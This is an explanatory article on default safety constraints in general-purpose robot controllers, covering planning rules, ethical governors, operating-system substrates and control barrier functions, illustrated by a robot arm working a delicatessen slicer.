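# Default safety constraints in general-purpose robot controllers

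## What it means to build safety into a robot's controller

A general-purpose robot is meant to carry out many different tasks on instruction, including tasks its makers did not list. Its controller is the software that turns goals and sensor readings into movements. Building safety into the controller means writing limits on the robot's behaviour into that software in advance, so that they apply during every task. Where these limits sit in the software and who may change them affect how well they protect people and how much they interfere with tasks that call for an exception.

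Suppose an employee tells a robot arm behind a delicatessen counter to slice a ham on the slicing machine, while a colleague wraps orders beside it and sometimes reaches past the blade for paper. The blade is a hazard, a possible source of harm, and the instruction does not mention the colleague.

The base layer is the part of the controller that every task runs on and that an application developer does not write. If it has no representation of people, the arm will do the job the same way whether or not a hand is in the way. The developer of this application (one particular use of a robot, with its tool, workpiece, workplace and people) then has to supply all the protection herself. She needs sensors that can detect a hand, even a gloved one half hidden by the ham. She has to decide how near is too near, which depends on how long the blade keeps turning after the power goes off. She writes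 the code that stops the motor, chooses what the arm does with the ham in the meantime, and sets the condition for starting again. Then she tests all of it with people who move in ways she did not plan for. If the shop later wants bread sliced on a different machine, she repeats much of this work, and a developer elsewhere who programs the same arm to trim hedges has to do all of it from scratch. An omission is easy to miss, because an arm with no protection works normally in every demonstration where nobody stands near it.

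If the controller's base layer already keeps moving blades away from hands, the person setting up a robot to use a food slicer mostly has to describe the task and the equipment, such as where the blade is, how to switch it off, and how thick the slices should be. Some safety work remains. The slicer stands on the counter and the arm can't move its blade away from a hand, so the controller has to keep the motor off or stop it, and someone has to give it control of the switch. The person setting up the robot also has to check that the cameras can see the whole counter. A rule about blades won't prevent a finger from getting caught between the sliding carriage and the frame, or protect a customer who is allergic to whatever the machine cut last.

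### Where a constraint can sit

Controllers usually work in layers. The top layer, planning, turns "slice the ham" into steps: fetch the ham, seat it on the carriage, start the blade, push, collect the slices. Below it, a task sequence runs those steps in order, checks whether each one succeeded and selects the next action after a failure. At the bottom, motor commands set the position, speed or torque of each joint, often hundreds of times a second. These layers are less distinct in some recent robots. A vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions, can do most of the work of turning a spoken request into movement, usually with a conventional motor layer running underneath.

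A constraint in the planning layer rules out whole plans. The planner might discard any plan that runs the slicer while someone is working within reach of it, and wait or fetch a different tool instead. This layer has the most information about the purpose of the job, but a plan goes out of date as soon as the person moves. In the task sequence, the constraint is a condition that must hold throughout a step, such as the blade turning only while the space around it is empty. If the condition fails, the sequence pauses and resumes later. A constraint on motor commands acts fastest and comes last, so it can catch mistakes from the layers above. It might cap the arm's speed or pushing force, or cut the motor at a set distance. A safety filter, which checks each proposed command and changes it as little as needed to keep the robot within a safe set of states, normally works at this level. However,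 this layer has little information. Position, speed and force alone barely distinguish a forearm from a piece of meat, so another part of the system has to identify the person's hand or arm.

### Constraints, defaults and overrides

Engineers can also discourage a dangerous movement without forbidding it, by making safety one goal among several. The controller then gives each possible movement a score such as T + wR, where T is the time it takes in seconds, R is a penalty that grows as the blade gets closer to a hand, and w is a weight that the designer picks. It chooses the movement with the lowest score. If w is 10 and slicing on while the colleague reaches for paper carries a penalty of 0.2, the danger adds as much to the score as two seconds of delay. The controller will therefore slice on if waiting for her would take three seconds. A weight of 100 would make the danger count as much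 as twenty seconds of delay, but the controller would still slice on if a long queue of customers made the delay longer than that.

A constraint prevents the controller from trading safety for speed. The controller looks for the shortest time T only among movements that keep the distance d between the hand and the moving blade at or above a minimum, d ≥ d_min, however much time a closer movement would save. It can still weigh other goals, such as reducing waste or noise, within that limit. Sometimes no movement satisfies the constraint, or satisfies all the constraints at once, so the designer has to provide a fallback, which is usually to stop.

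A default constraint holds in every application unless someone with authority changes it, whereas a fixed prohibition always holds for everybody. An override is a deliberate, authorised suspension or alteration of a default constraint. A technician who has to watch the blade turn to find a fault has a good reason for one. In ordinary software any user may change a default setting at will, but on a robot the change requires authority. Whoever grants an override has to decide which constraint it affects, for which task and for how long. An employee in a hurry should probably not be able to grant one by telling the arm to carry on.

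### Easy and hard cases

An easy case is a foreseeable hazard, such as a hand beside a turning slicer blade, where almost everyone agrees on the right response. In a hard case, the usual rule has a legitimate exception, or rules or interests conflict. For example, if a worker's sleeve catches in the slicer, freeing her may mean turning the blade backwards with her hand right next to it, which the usual rule forbids.

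In *Machine Ethics*, a collection of essays on giving machines ethical principles, Anderson and Anderson compare a cash machine with an eldercare robot. The cash machine raises ethical questions because it should not give one customer's money to another, and if it does, the bank needs a way to limit the harm without exposing the customer's transactions. But its designers can list everything it might do in advance, which makes the safeguards relatively simple to build. An eldercare robot has to weigh several ethically significant factors in many situations, including some that its designers will not have anticipated.

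Even a simple robot can meet both easy and hard cases within a minute, and the delicatessen arm will too. In the same book, Anderson and Anderson describe a demonstration video of a mobile robot that does little more than set and give reminders. It asks a woman whether she has taken her medication, has her show the empty pillbox, and lectures her on the importance of taking it. A relative watches over the internet, with no hint that the woman knows. The robot has so few actions that its designers could have listed them all, but they could not list in advance the situation of the person in front of it, including whether she is a competent adult who resents the lecture or whether she had agreed to the camera.

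Susan Leigh Anderson's chapter, as Anderson and Anderson summarise it, argues that a machine's ethical theory need not resolve every dilemma, because machines work in specific, limited domains, and that people should not let machines act autonomously where the correct behaviour is controversial. This advice suits a general-purpose robot much less well than a cash machine, because the robot's owner chooses its domain after the maker has shipped it. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of systems that researchers had built or specified, object that holding a machine back does not avoid the moral problem, since a decision not to act also has a moral side. A robot arm that freezes while someone's sleeve winds into a slicer is an example of such a decision.

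### Safety by design and reasoning about ethics

James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), distinguishes designing a machine to avoid bad outcomes from designing one to reason about them, using terms he had introduced a few years earlier. Any robot whose actions could harm or benefit people is potentially an ethical impact agent. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, typically safety or security, built into its design. Moor's examples are devices that warn pilots when they are near the ground, and cash machines that check available funds and limit daily withdrawals. He calls these built-in responses "designed reflexes". An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have features like consciousness and free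 will, which Moor thinks robot ethics can leave aside.

A default constraint on blades and hands makes the arm an implicit ethical agent. The people who wrote the base layer did the ethical thinking beforehand, and at the counter the controller only measures a distance. Moor expected few objections to building such machines, but he wrote that to aim only for implicit agents is "to be content with too little". In 2009 he also named what is probably the most serious objection to his own more ambitious aim, which is that ethics depends heavily on common-sense knowledge and computers lacked much of it. The objection has since lost some of its force, but how much is an empirical question.

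The two kinds are less distinct than their names suggest. Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot* discusses a robot that simulates the consequences of each possible next action and chooses one by hard-coded rules for minimising harm. The article argues that the robot does, in a sense, reason about ethics, even though it cannot depart from its rules or justify its choice afterwards. Tolmeijer and colleagues find Moor's scheme of little help for telling systems apart technically, and note that it is debatable whether an autopilot is an agent at all. For a robot's controller, the useful part of the distinction is whether the judgement is made once for all jobs, at design time, or on the spot.

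Making the decision at design time shifts the difficulty to forming the inputs to the safety rule. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* proposes, as a research device, a setting with a single ethical rule, such as a ban on harming humans. A perfect ethical reasoner for that setting would be trivial to write, so any wrong act by the robot would come from how it forms the rule's inputs. The delicatessen arm is in nearly the same position. The blade should obviously stop before it cuts a colleague, and if she loses a fingertip, the most likely reason is that the vision system mistook her glove for part of the ham.

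### The maxim about easy and hard things

Settling easy cases in the base layer while leaving hard ones programmable resembles a well-known software maxim. "Making Easy Things Easy and Hard Things Possible" is the subtitle of *Learning Perl*, a textbook on the programming language Perl. Larry Wall, who created the language, used almost the same words in his June 1998 foreword to the *Perl Cookbook*. The idea is older. *On making simple things easy and complex things possible*, a draft essay on interface design by Lea Verou, credits the computer scientist Alan Kay with "Simple things should be simple, complex things should be possible". Designers at Xerox were trying to follow Kay's rule by the early 1980s, and they found that making common things simple sometimes made uncommon things harder.

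The preface to *Programming Perl* describes languages that make a few things easy and almost everything else nearly impossible, and others that make everything equally difficult. Robots can fail in both ways. An arm with nothing but fixed prohibitions would be safe around hands but useless to the technician looking for a fault in the slicer. If its base layer were empty, the arm would allow anything, and every developer would have to rebuild the same protection. Perl also has a small precedent for default constraints. It can trace which data came from insecure sources and block dangerous operations before they happen, which guards against accidents when programmers are thinking about something else.

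For a robot, the first half of the maxim means that protection against everyday hazards must be in place before the developer writes any code, and must keep working in jobs the makers never imagined. The second half means that developers must be able to program exceptions. In her essay, Verou warns of a "usability cliff", where a small increase in a task's complexity forces a large increase in effort. Her example is the standard web video player, whose controls a developer can either accept whole or rebuild from scratch. The equivalent on a robot would be a single switch that turns off the base layer. A developer who needed the blade to run with a hand five centimetres closer than the default allows would then lose the limits on force and speed as well. An override that adjusts one constraint for one task avoids this.

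The analogy has a limit, which Verou acknowledges when she lists safety among the reasons why making everything possible may be undesirable. A programmer who misuses a powerful language mostly spoils their own work, but a developer who misjudges an override on the slicing arm can injure the colleague wrapping orders, who did not write the program and may not know that anyone changed it.

### What general-purpose robots do at present

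The robots that companies sold or tested under this description in 2026 mostly did simpler work than slicing ham next to a person. n-tv's *Humanoide Roboter* (2026) lists car plants, logistics firms and households as places where companies were testing humanoids. GXO Logistics and the robot maker Apptronik aim to put up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids into warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The Chinese company Robotera has had 45 humanoids sorting parcels at a China Post centre in Hangzhou in a trial that began in April, and plans to place thousands in logistics centres in 2027. The Russian technology site iXBT, relaying a Bloomberg report in *Китайская Robotera рассчитывает отправить тысячи гуманоидных роботов сортировать посылки в 2027 году* (2026), gives the company's own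 figures of about 1,200 parcels an hour at peak and an accuracy above 90%. A mistake in every ten or twenty parcels is probably acceptable on a sorting line, but that error rate would be unacceptable for a robot using a blade.

The average price of a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. The same article notes that a robot that can do a task once is far easier to make than one that can do it hundreds of times a day for years, and predicts that the first jobs will be low-value, low-intensity work, perhaps around the home. If that is right, it matters for safety, because a warehouse with trained staff and one task for its robot can have an engineer examine that task, while a household has no engineer to examine the dozens of jobs it will give its robot, some of them involving knives.

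People who work on the problem hold three views of what it means to build safety into a robot's controller. Some would put simple default limits in the base layer, so that common hazards need no fresh work and developers can still program the difficult cases. Others insist on assessing each application. They hold that danger arises from the particular combination of tool, workpiece, workplace and people, so only a risk assessment, a study of how likely and severe the possible harms are, can establish whether a given use is safe. A third group would leave the judgement to the robot's general model, because no list of limits drawn up in advance can cover everything a general-purpose robot will meet. The model would perhaps be guided by a robot constitution, a set of natural-language rules it uses to judge proposed actions.

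## The case for ethical rules beneath every application

Researchers were arguing for rules in the base layer long before anyone could buy a general-purpose robot. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) takes its title from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Weld and Etzioni imagined a construction robot that is ordered to fill a pothole. It fills the hole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. They also imagined a program that is ordered to free up disk space and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. Both machines carried out their orders, but the people who gave the orders had left out what they took for granted.

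The main argument for the base layer is that it spares people like the developer at the delicatessen from redoing the safety work for each new goal. People write the rule once, in terms that do not mention any particular job, and the software that builds every plan applies it. The alternative is to engineer each of the machine's interactions with its surroundings so that no harm results. Weld and Etzioni rejected this because somebody would have to repeat the work for every goal, and a general-purpose machine should handle many. Somebody would also have to repeat it for every user with a different notion of harm.

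The planner accepts any plan that reaches the goal and satisfies the constraints. It does not give every outcome a numerical score, because finding the best-scoring plan can, in the worst case, mean examining every plan.

### Two kinds of constraint

A planner of this type has a list of facts about the world and, for each action the machine can take, a list of the facts that action changes. It starts from the goal and adds actions until the sequence leads from the present state to the goal.

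Weld and Etzioni added two kinds of constraint. The stronger one, dont-disturb(C), forbids the planner to make a condition C false at any point. Let W₀ be the state of the world when the order arrives, and W_j the state after the jth action in a plan of n actions. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and for every person or object that C might refer to:

if C is true in W₀, then C is true in W_j.

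The machine therefore has no duty to make C true if it was false at the outset. An agent told to keep someone's files private must not expose any of them, but it can ignore a file that was already public. Any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent, because a machine that does nothing satisfies them all. If rules instead require a condition to hold over some period, no algorithm can decide in every case whether they contradict each other. Many people would write rules for a robot's base layer over many years, so it helps if a new rule can never contradict an old one, though a new rule can still leave the robot with no permissible way to do a job.

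The weaker constraint, restore(C), lets the machine make C false temporarily. If C was true when the user gave the order, it must be true again when the plan is finished, unless the goal requires it to be false. In Weld and Etzioni's ranking, a dont-disturb constraint overrides the user's order, and the order overrides a restore constraint.

### Slicing the ham under these rules

Suppose the base layer contains dont-disturb(unhurt(p)) for every person p, and restore(closed(guard)). An employee asks for sliced ham. The slicer's guard is closed, and a colleague, still unhurt, has her hand next to the blade, where the wrapping paper lies. The planner considers adding the action "push the carriage with the blade running", which has the conditional effect of making unhurt(p) false for anyone whose hand is at the blade. Before adding any action, the planner compares each of the action's effects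 with each constraint, and here it finds a conflict. Weld and Etzioni gave the planner four ways to respond.

It can "disavow" the effect if the effect was already true at the start, since the action would then change nothing. That fails here because the colleague is unhurt. It can "confront" the effect by keeping the action and adding a subgoal that makes the harmful condition false when the action takes place. For the slicer, the subgoal is that no hand is at the blade during the push, and the arm might achieve it by moving the stack of paper to the colleague's side of the counter.

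The planner can also "evade" the conflict when the constraint allows alternatives. If the rule were "the blade is stopped or every hand is clear", the planner could start the blade after making sure that every hand was clear. In Weld and Etzioni's example, a program that may not delete a file without a copy on tape makes the copy first. If none of this works, the planner must "refuse" the action and look for another way to slice the ham, perhaps on a machine at the far end of the shop, and leave the ham unsliced if there is none.

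The planner treats closing the guard as secondary to serving the ham. In its first phase, it ignores tidiness and finds a safe plan, such as opening the guard, seating the ham, slicing it and taking out the slices. In the second phase, it reviews these actions, finds that the first one left the guard open, and adds a cleanup goal of closing it. If the hinge has jammed, the planner drops the cleanup goal and keeps the plan, so the customer gets the ham but the guard stays open.

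A shop owner might well want a stricter rule for the guard. A dont-disturb condition on the closed guard would be too strict, because the arm could then never open it to put the ham in. She probably needs dont-disturb(stopped(blade) or closed(guard)), which allows the guard to be open only while the blade is stopped. A person has to think of this rule, but the planner can then enforce it easily.

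Careless wording can also remove protection. If the colleague has already cut her thumb that morning, unhurt(p) is false for her when the order arrives, so the planner has nothing to preserve and can disavow any further injury to her. A rule about each finger separately, or about new cuts, would fix this.

### What the planner has to know

Weld and Etzioni assumed that the machine has complete and correct information about the initial state of the world, that only the machine's actions change anything, and that those actions have predictable effects. None of these assumptions is true behind a delicatessen counter. The arm's plan treats the colleague's hand as staying wherever the plan leaves it, so once the paper has moved, the planner classifies the blade as safe, even if she then reaches across for her phone. The arm also cannot plan to wait until she has finished, because nobody else moves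 in the planner's model and waiting would therefore change nothing.

The guarantee therefore applies to the plan as evaluated in the planner's model, and it is only as reliable as that model. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged this and listed weakening these assumptions as the most important question they had left open. They presented the paper as a call to arms and did not claim to have found the right formalisation of harm.

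They were just as cautious about the second half of Asimov's law. A machine with a duty to prevent harm from any source might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers. They also expected users to find this vigilance extremely annoying. Under their scheme, the arm must not cut the colleague but need not stop her from cutting herself.

### A governor in front of the motors

Weld and Etzioni's rules take effect while the machine is planning. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, put his between the software that chooses actions and the hardware that carries them out. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009), by Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, describes a prototype for armed military robots. The governor is named after the mechanical device that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep them within safe limits.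 Engineers can add it to an existing robot without rebuilding the rest of the robot's software.

The governor receives the robot's proposed action, its sensor output, information about the mission area, and a set of stored constraints. Each constraint is either a prohibition or an obligation. Its record contains a logical formula, the law or order behind it, a plain-language description, and a switch that makes it active or inactive. One prohibition, for instance, applies when the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. Constraints from the laws of war stay in a long-term store, and those for a single mission go into a short-term one.

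This arrangement already separates defaults from overrides. An operator can use the switch to override a constraint, but changing the long-term store requires a special two-key permission, so the most general rules are the hardest to alter.

Whenever the robot proposes to use lethal force, the governor goes through the following steps:

1. It turns the sensor and mission data into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
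2. It tests the active prohibitions against these statements. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the action.
3. It tests the obligations. At least one must require force, so the absence of a prohibition is not enough.
4. It searches the available weapons and release positions for the combination that does the least harm to bystanders and buildings. If even that does too much damage for a target of the given importance, it blocks the action.

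After blocking an action, the governor substitutes a non-lethal one, which in the prototype meant continuing the mission. It also alerts the operator and reports the failed constraint to the planning software so that the robot can look for an alternative.

Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In the other, an enemy convoy is stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor finds a release position that spares both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and allows the attack. The weapon data and the thresholds for acceptable damage were hypothetical. The scenarios show that the software applies its rules as written, but whether it should risk the lives of the people in the taxi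 depends on a table that somebody filled in beforehand.

A governor for the delicatessen arm could be much simpler. It would need to prohibit moving the carriage while the blade is turning and a hand is within reach, and to report to the planner that a hand is in the way. It would hardly need the third step, since the arm should be able to slice ham without being obligated to. Like the original, it could stop or modify a proposed action but not begin one. If a sleeve caught in the slicer, the governor could not reverse the blade unless another part of the controller proposed it. The roboticist Alan Winfield later built an ethical layer that simulates the outcomes of several possible actions, which gives it more to choose from.

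Such checks have the advantage of being quick. e-HAIL's *Beyond Asimov*, from the University of Michigan, gives the example of a child running into traffic, when there is no time to weigh costs and benefits but a simple rule can produce an immediate response. It adds that quick responses are sometimes wrong, so a robot must be able to improve its rules from feedback and explain its decisions to people. The plain-language descriptions in Arkin's constraints help with explanation, but the military governor did not learn new rules in the field. Arkin has said that his group deliberately left out such learning because it feared a robot would start to generalise its targets.

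### Moving the governor into health care

Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, asked Arkin whether the same design could control personal care robots, which do ordinary jobs around people. Arkin said he believed it could, and that the "whole point of the architecture" was to be generalisable instead of tied to particular circumstances. His group had not yet looked at service robots in the traditional sense, but it had built what it called an intervening ethical governor for health care.

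That system is for people with early Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The disease can weaken the facial muscles so that patients' expressions no longer show what they feel, and their relationships with their caregivers may suffer. The robot watches both people and steps in to encourage better behaviour if they start to yell at each other or one of them begins to leave the room. Its rules come from occupational therapy guides instead of the laws of war. It also models the caregiver's empathy and the patient's shame and embarrassment so that it can give gentler cues before a conflict reaches that point. In early 2017 the group was testing it on people aged 50 or older and had not yet begun tests with patients.

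This is only limited evidence that the architecture generalises. The group had to replace all the rules and switch from constraints to a rule-based version. The governor's task also changed, from vetoing the robot's own actions in the military version to reacting to what two people are doing to each other in the health-care version. Arkin said the hard part was recognising when someone's dignity was at stake.

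He also told Weng that nobody could capture all the laws of war or all human morality, and that the military system should operate only in narrow situations such as clearing a building. The two statements are compatible if the architecture is general and each set of rules is narrow. But if a robot's owner chooses its jobs, somebody would have to write new rules for each one. The base layer can avoid this only for rules that stay the same across jobs. A rule to keep moving blades away from hands is a good candidate, but a rule to protect a patient's dignity probably isn't.

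### Rules in the operating system

An operating system is the software through which all programs on a machine reach its hardware. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, argue that ethical control placed anywhere above this level will be "at best dangerously brittle".

The argument opens with a parable set in 2084. A health-care company that runs humanoid robots to look after dying patients buys a "deep-empathy" module from a start-up, and an executive approves it as harmless. One robot is caring for a man with leukaemia whose six-year-old daughter will probably end up on the streets when he dies. Among his possessions, the robot finds an old television drama in which a chemistry teacher with cancer makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family. The empathy module leads the robot to adopt the same plan.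 Its operating system has a few shallow checks that would stop it from shooting a person, but they do not catch this. In a second story, terrorists steal a military robot whose ethical software sits above the operating system, and they simply delete that software.

The proposed remedy is an "ethical substrate", a layer between all the robot's higher-level software and its sensors and motors. Every plan and action must pass through it, and ideally every change to the robot's software would too. With a substrate in place, the builders of the empathy module would not need to give it general ethical judgement, which they had neither the expertise nor a business reason to do.

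The technical argument is that modules can be harmless separately but dangerous together. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suppose that each module comes with a list of what it treats as obligatory, optional and forbidden, and a record of its abilities and knowledge. A weak system checks each module separately for contradictions. The substrate combines the information from all the modules with the robot's own rules and knowledge, and checks whether the combination implies a contradiction.

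They illustrate this with a simplified version of the parable:

- The empathy module makes it obligatory to take care of the patient's needs.
- An information-gathering module has established that the patient needs money and that the robot has no other legal activity open to it.
- The robot's own knowledge includes the following: taking care of someone who needs money means giving him money, giving money requires having it, and having it requires either selling drugs or some other legal activity.
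- Selling drugs is illegal, and the designers have forbidden illegal acts.

The empathy module passes on its own, since it has no information about the patient's finances. The information-gathering module also passes, since it creates no obligations. Together, they oblige the robot to do something forbidden, and a standard theorem prover found the contradiction.

Something similar could happen at the delicatessen. Suppose one module makes the arm finish every order within two minutes, and another lets it run the blade at double speed on busy days. Each might be acceptable on its own. With both installed, the blade may take longer to stop than the first module allows for, and neither supplier would have had a reason to test the combination.

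### What the operating-system level adds

The strongest argument for this design is that a check every command must pass through covers even modules from suppliers who never thought about safety, and no application developer can forget to call it. The second advantage is that only a component with access to all the modules can find conflicts between them.

The argument that the substrate resists tampering is weaker. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord compare ethical software above the operating system to the speed limiters in many cars, which owners can disable without making the car harder to drive. They describe a future in which the substrate prevents people from removing a robot's ethics so easily, but they stipulate this without demonstrating it. An owner who can replace the whole operating system can replace the substrate as well. Makers can make removal much harder by tying the substrate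 so closely to everything else that the robot stops working without it, but they must then provide an override for any legitimate exception.

None of this shows that the rules are right. In the drug example, the substrate detects a contradiction only because the designers forbade illegal acts. Without that ban, the same plan would pass. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that a ban on illegal acts may not always be appropriate.

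Finding a contradiction also doesn't settle which of the conflicting statements to remove. The suggested remedies are to discard the new module or to make the fewest changes that restore consistency. In one example, a sensible repair would remove the claim that caring for a poor patient means giving him money. Removing the ban on illegal acts would also take only one change, but it would leave the robot free to sell drugs. A person still has to judge which repair is better.

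They hope that engineers will one day formally verify the substrate, which means proving mathematically that the code meets its specification. They acknowledge that very few people have the training for this, and such a proof would not show that the specification was a good one. They also acknowledge that their recommendation was far from being put into practice. The laboratory had no access to the operating systems of health-care or military robots. The ethical system it was building ran only when the software classified a situation as ethically charged, so it did not meet the requirement that every action pass through an ethical layer.

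The quality of a rule matters more when it sits beneath every application. If the manufacturer underestimates how long a blade takes to stop, every arm it sells has the same fault, whether the arm slices meat or trims hedges. But one correction can also fix every arm, whereas a thousand developers who had each written their own rule would have to find their mistakes separately.

### Adding constraints as abilities grow

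Nobody could write a complete set of such rules at the outset. In *Adaptation of Programmed Constraints* (2011), the philosopher Thomas Powers proposes an incrementalist account of machine ethics, in which people keep adapting the programmed constraints as computers gain new abilities that matter morally. This makes progress possible while knowledge of both ethics and engineering is still limited. In his view, it also suggests that the work can go ahead without first settling whether computers are intelligent or autonomous.

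A robot that can only carry boxes needs limits on speed and force. It needs a rule about blades once it can operate a slicer, and one about hot oil only once it can use a fryer. Each new rule covers a capability that people can examine, so the makers do not have to anticipate everything.

*Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* describes a stricter version, in which ethics modules work like device drivers, the small programs that let a computer use a printer or a camera. Its example is a robot that carries a gun, gives tax advice and drives on roads. Each of these capabilities is automatically disabled unless the robot has a valid module for the corresponding gun laws, tax code or traffic rules in the relevant jurisdiction. A central authority would issue the modules. Under this scheme, the delicatessen arm could not switch on a slicer until someone had installed the rules for blades.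 If someone forgot to install them, the arm would not slice at all, which people would notice at once, instead of slicing dangerously.

The approach works best when abilities arrive one at a time and somebody announces them. A general-purpose robot can also gain abilities by combining ones it already has. An arm that can open drawers and grip handles can use a knife, even if its makers never released a cutting function and so never added a rule for one. Dont-disturb constraints help with part of this problem because they refer to a result, such as a cut finger, rather than a particular ability. They apply to the knife once the planner's model includes the fact that knives cut.

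### Rules and the robot's vocabulary

That last condition leads to the objection, which applies to every proposal so far, that a rule in the base layer can only constrain what its vocabulary can describe. *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, from the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), recalls a researcher telling the press that a robot obeyed Asimov's First Law because it could avoid people, when it was actually avoiding heat sources. The robot had no representation of a person. A similar robot at the delicatessen might keep the blade away from a hot ham but fail to react to a hand in a cold, wet glove.

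Weld and Etzioni's planner has the same problem in its action descriptions, where someone has to list every fact that each action changes. If nobody has recorded that the sliding carriage can trap a finger against the frame, the planner will find no conflict with dont-disturb(unhurt(p)) and will treat the action as safe. The constraint refers to injury in general, but it protects people only from injuries that appear in the action descriptions. Similarly, Arkin's governor protects a hospital only if the hospital is in its data.

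Supporters of the base layer can reply that easy cases do not need a rich vocabulary. A crude rule is often good enough if its mistakes are harmless. The robot that avoided heat did keep away from warm people, and stopping occasionally for a radiator would have delayed it by a few seconds. Distances and speeds need even less interpretation, and a controller can enforce numerical limits on them. If the vocabulary proves too small, the makers can extend it one hazard at a time, as Powers proposes.

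The slicer is a harder case than this reply suggests, because it has to cut something soft to be useful. A rule that stopped the motor for anything resembling flesh would prevent the arm from slicing ham. The makers could treat only what is inside the carriage's clamp as food and everything else near the blade as a possible hand, which would avoid the need to tell meat from fingers. But the base layer would then need the clamp's location, which differs between slicers.

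## How a controller keeps a blade away from a hand

The distance between a blade and a hand is measured in metres whatever the job, so a rule about it needs few terms. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) define physical safety as keeping the robot and its surroundings out of a set of unsafe physical states. They credit this short, general definition with decades of progress, and the resulting methods now run on cars, drones and four-legged robots.

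The mathematics is easiest to follow when the arm can move the blade. Suppose the delicatessen gives its arm a carving knife to cut the end pieces that no longer fit the slicer.

### The safety filter

Let x be the state, a list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment, such as the arm's joint angles and the position of the nearest hand. The engineer chooses a function h(x) that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For the knife, the simplest choice is

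h = d − 0.1,

where d is the distance in metres between the knife and the hand. A state is then unsafe if the knife is less than 10 cm away.

A filter that did nothing until h reached zero would have to stop the arm dead at that moment. A better filter limits how fast h may fall on the way there. Writing ḣ for the rate of change of h, and α for a positive number that the designer picks, it requires

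ḣ ≥ −αh.

When the knife is far from the hand, h is large and the knife may approach quickly. The permitted approach speed falls as h falls, and reaches zero at the boundary. If every safe state has an available command that satisfies this condition, engineers call h a control barrier function. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) is an early statement of the method, with cars as the intended application.

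Many times a second, the filter receives a requested command u_req from whatever software is doing the task, and solves a small problem:

minimise ‖u − u_req‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x).

If the requested command satisfies the condition, the filter passes it through unchanged. Otherwise, the filter sends the closest command that does. For most arms, ḣ depends linearly on the command, so finding the closest command is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in a few milliseconds.

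If α is 2 per second and the hand stays still, a knife 0.5 m away has h = 0.4, so the distance may shrink by at most 0.8 m/s. The filter allows a request to approach at 0.5 m/s and reduces a request for 1.2 m/s to 0.8 m/s. At 0.2 m, h is 0.1 and the limit is 0.2 m/s. If the arm always approaches at the limit, h(t) = 0.4e^(−2t), so the knife is about 15 cm from the hand after one second and just under 11 cm after two, and it never quite reaches 10 cm. Movement that keeps the distance constant isn't limited, so the knife can still pass sideways at full speed.

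A moving hand can force the arm to retreat. If the hand approaches the knife at 1.6 m/s from 0.5 m away, the distance is still allowed to shrink at only 0.8 m/s, so the arm has to retreat at 0.8 m/s. If the arm can manage only 0.5 m/s, the distance shrinks at 1.1 m/s and no permitted command exists. A larger α only postpones the problem. With α = 4, the arm could stand still while the hand was 0.5 m away, but it would have to retreat at the hand's full 1.6 m/s by the time the hand was 10 cm away.

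### Finding a function that works

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the guarantee behind the filter. If h is a valid control barrier function and the controller satisfies the condition at every moment, a robot that starts in the safe set stays in it. The theorem also requires the functions to be smooth enough. At the boundary h is zero, so the condition becomes ḣ ≥ 0 and h cannot fall further. The argument does not depend on the task, so the filter is well suited to a base layer.

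Finding h is difficult. Wang and colleagues write that building a controller from a valid h is fairly straightforward, but that there is no universal formula for h and that motor limits complicate the design. The formula d − 0.1 works only for an arm that can change its speed instantly. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour, when no driver could prevent the crash. The safe set therefore has to exclude states that make a violation inevitable, as well as states that are already violations.

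For a knife moving at speed v towards a still hand, with a maximum deceleration a, this means subtracting the braking distance:

h = d − 0.1 − v²/(2a).

An arm that can stop from 1 m/s in 0.3 seconds travels 15 cm while braking, so it has to start braking 25 cm from the hand to stop 10 cm away.

The safe set, meaning the states from which the robot can avoid danger, is harder to work out for a robot with many joints and a moving obstacle. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds the largest safe set by computing, for each possible state, how close the robot would get to danger if it did its best from then on. But the usual way of solving it divides the range of every variable into a grid. Wang and colleagues use it on a simplified car with five variables, for which ten grid points each would give 100,000 states. An arm with seven joints has fourteen variables, a position and a speed for each joint,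 and the same coarse grid would have 100 trillion states. Engineers can train a neural network to approximate the solution, but someone then has to check the approximation. More often they accept a smaller safe set, and the arm keeps further away from people than it needs to.

### Speed and separation

Factories use an older rule, speed-and-separation monitoring, which needs no optimisation. The robot slows down as a person approaches and stops before the person can reach it. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work near people. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition of the main industrial robot standard puts that formula in a binding annex.

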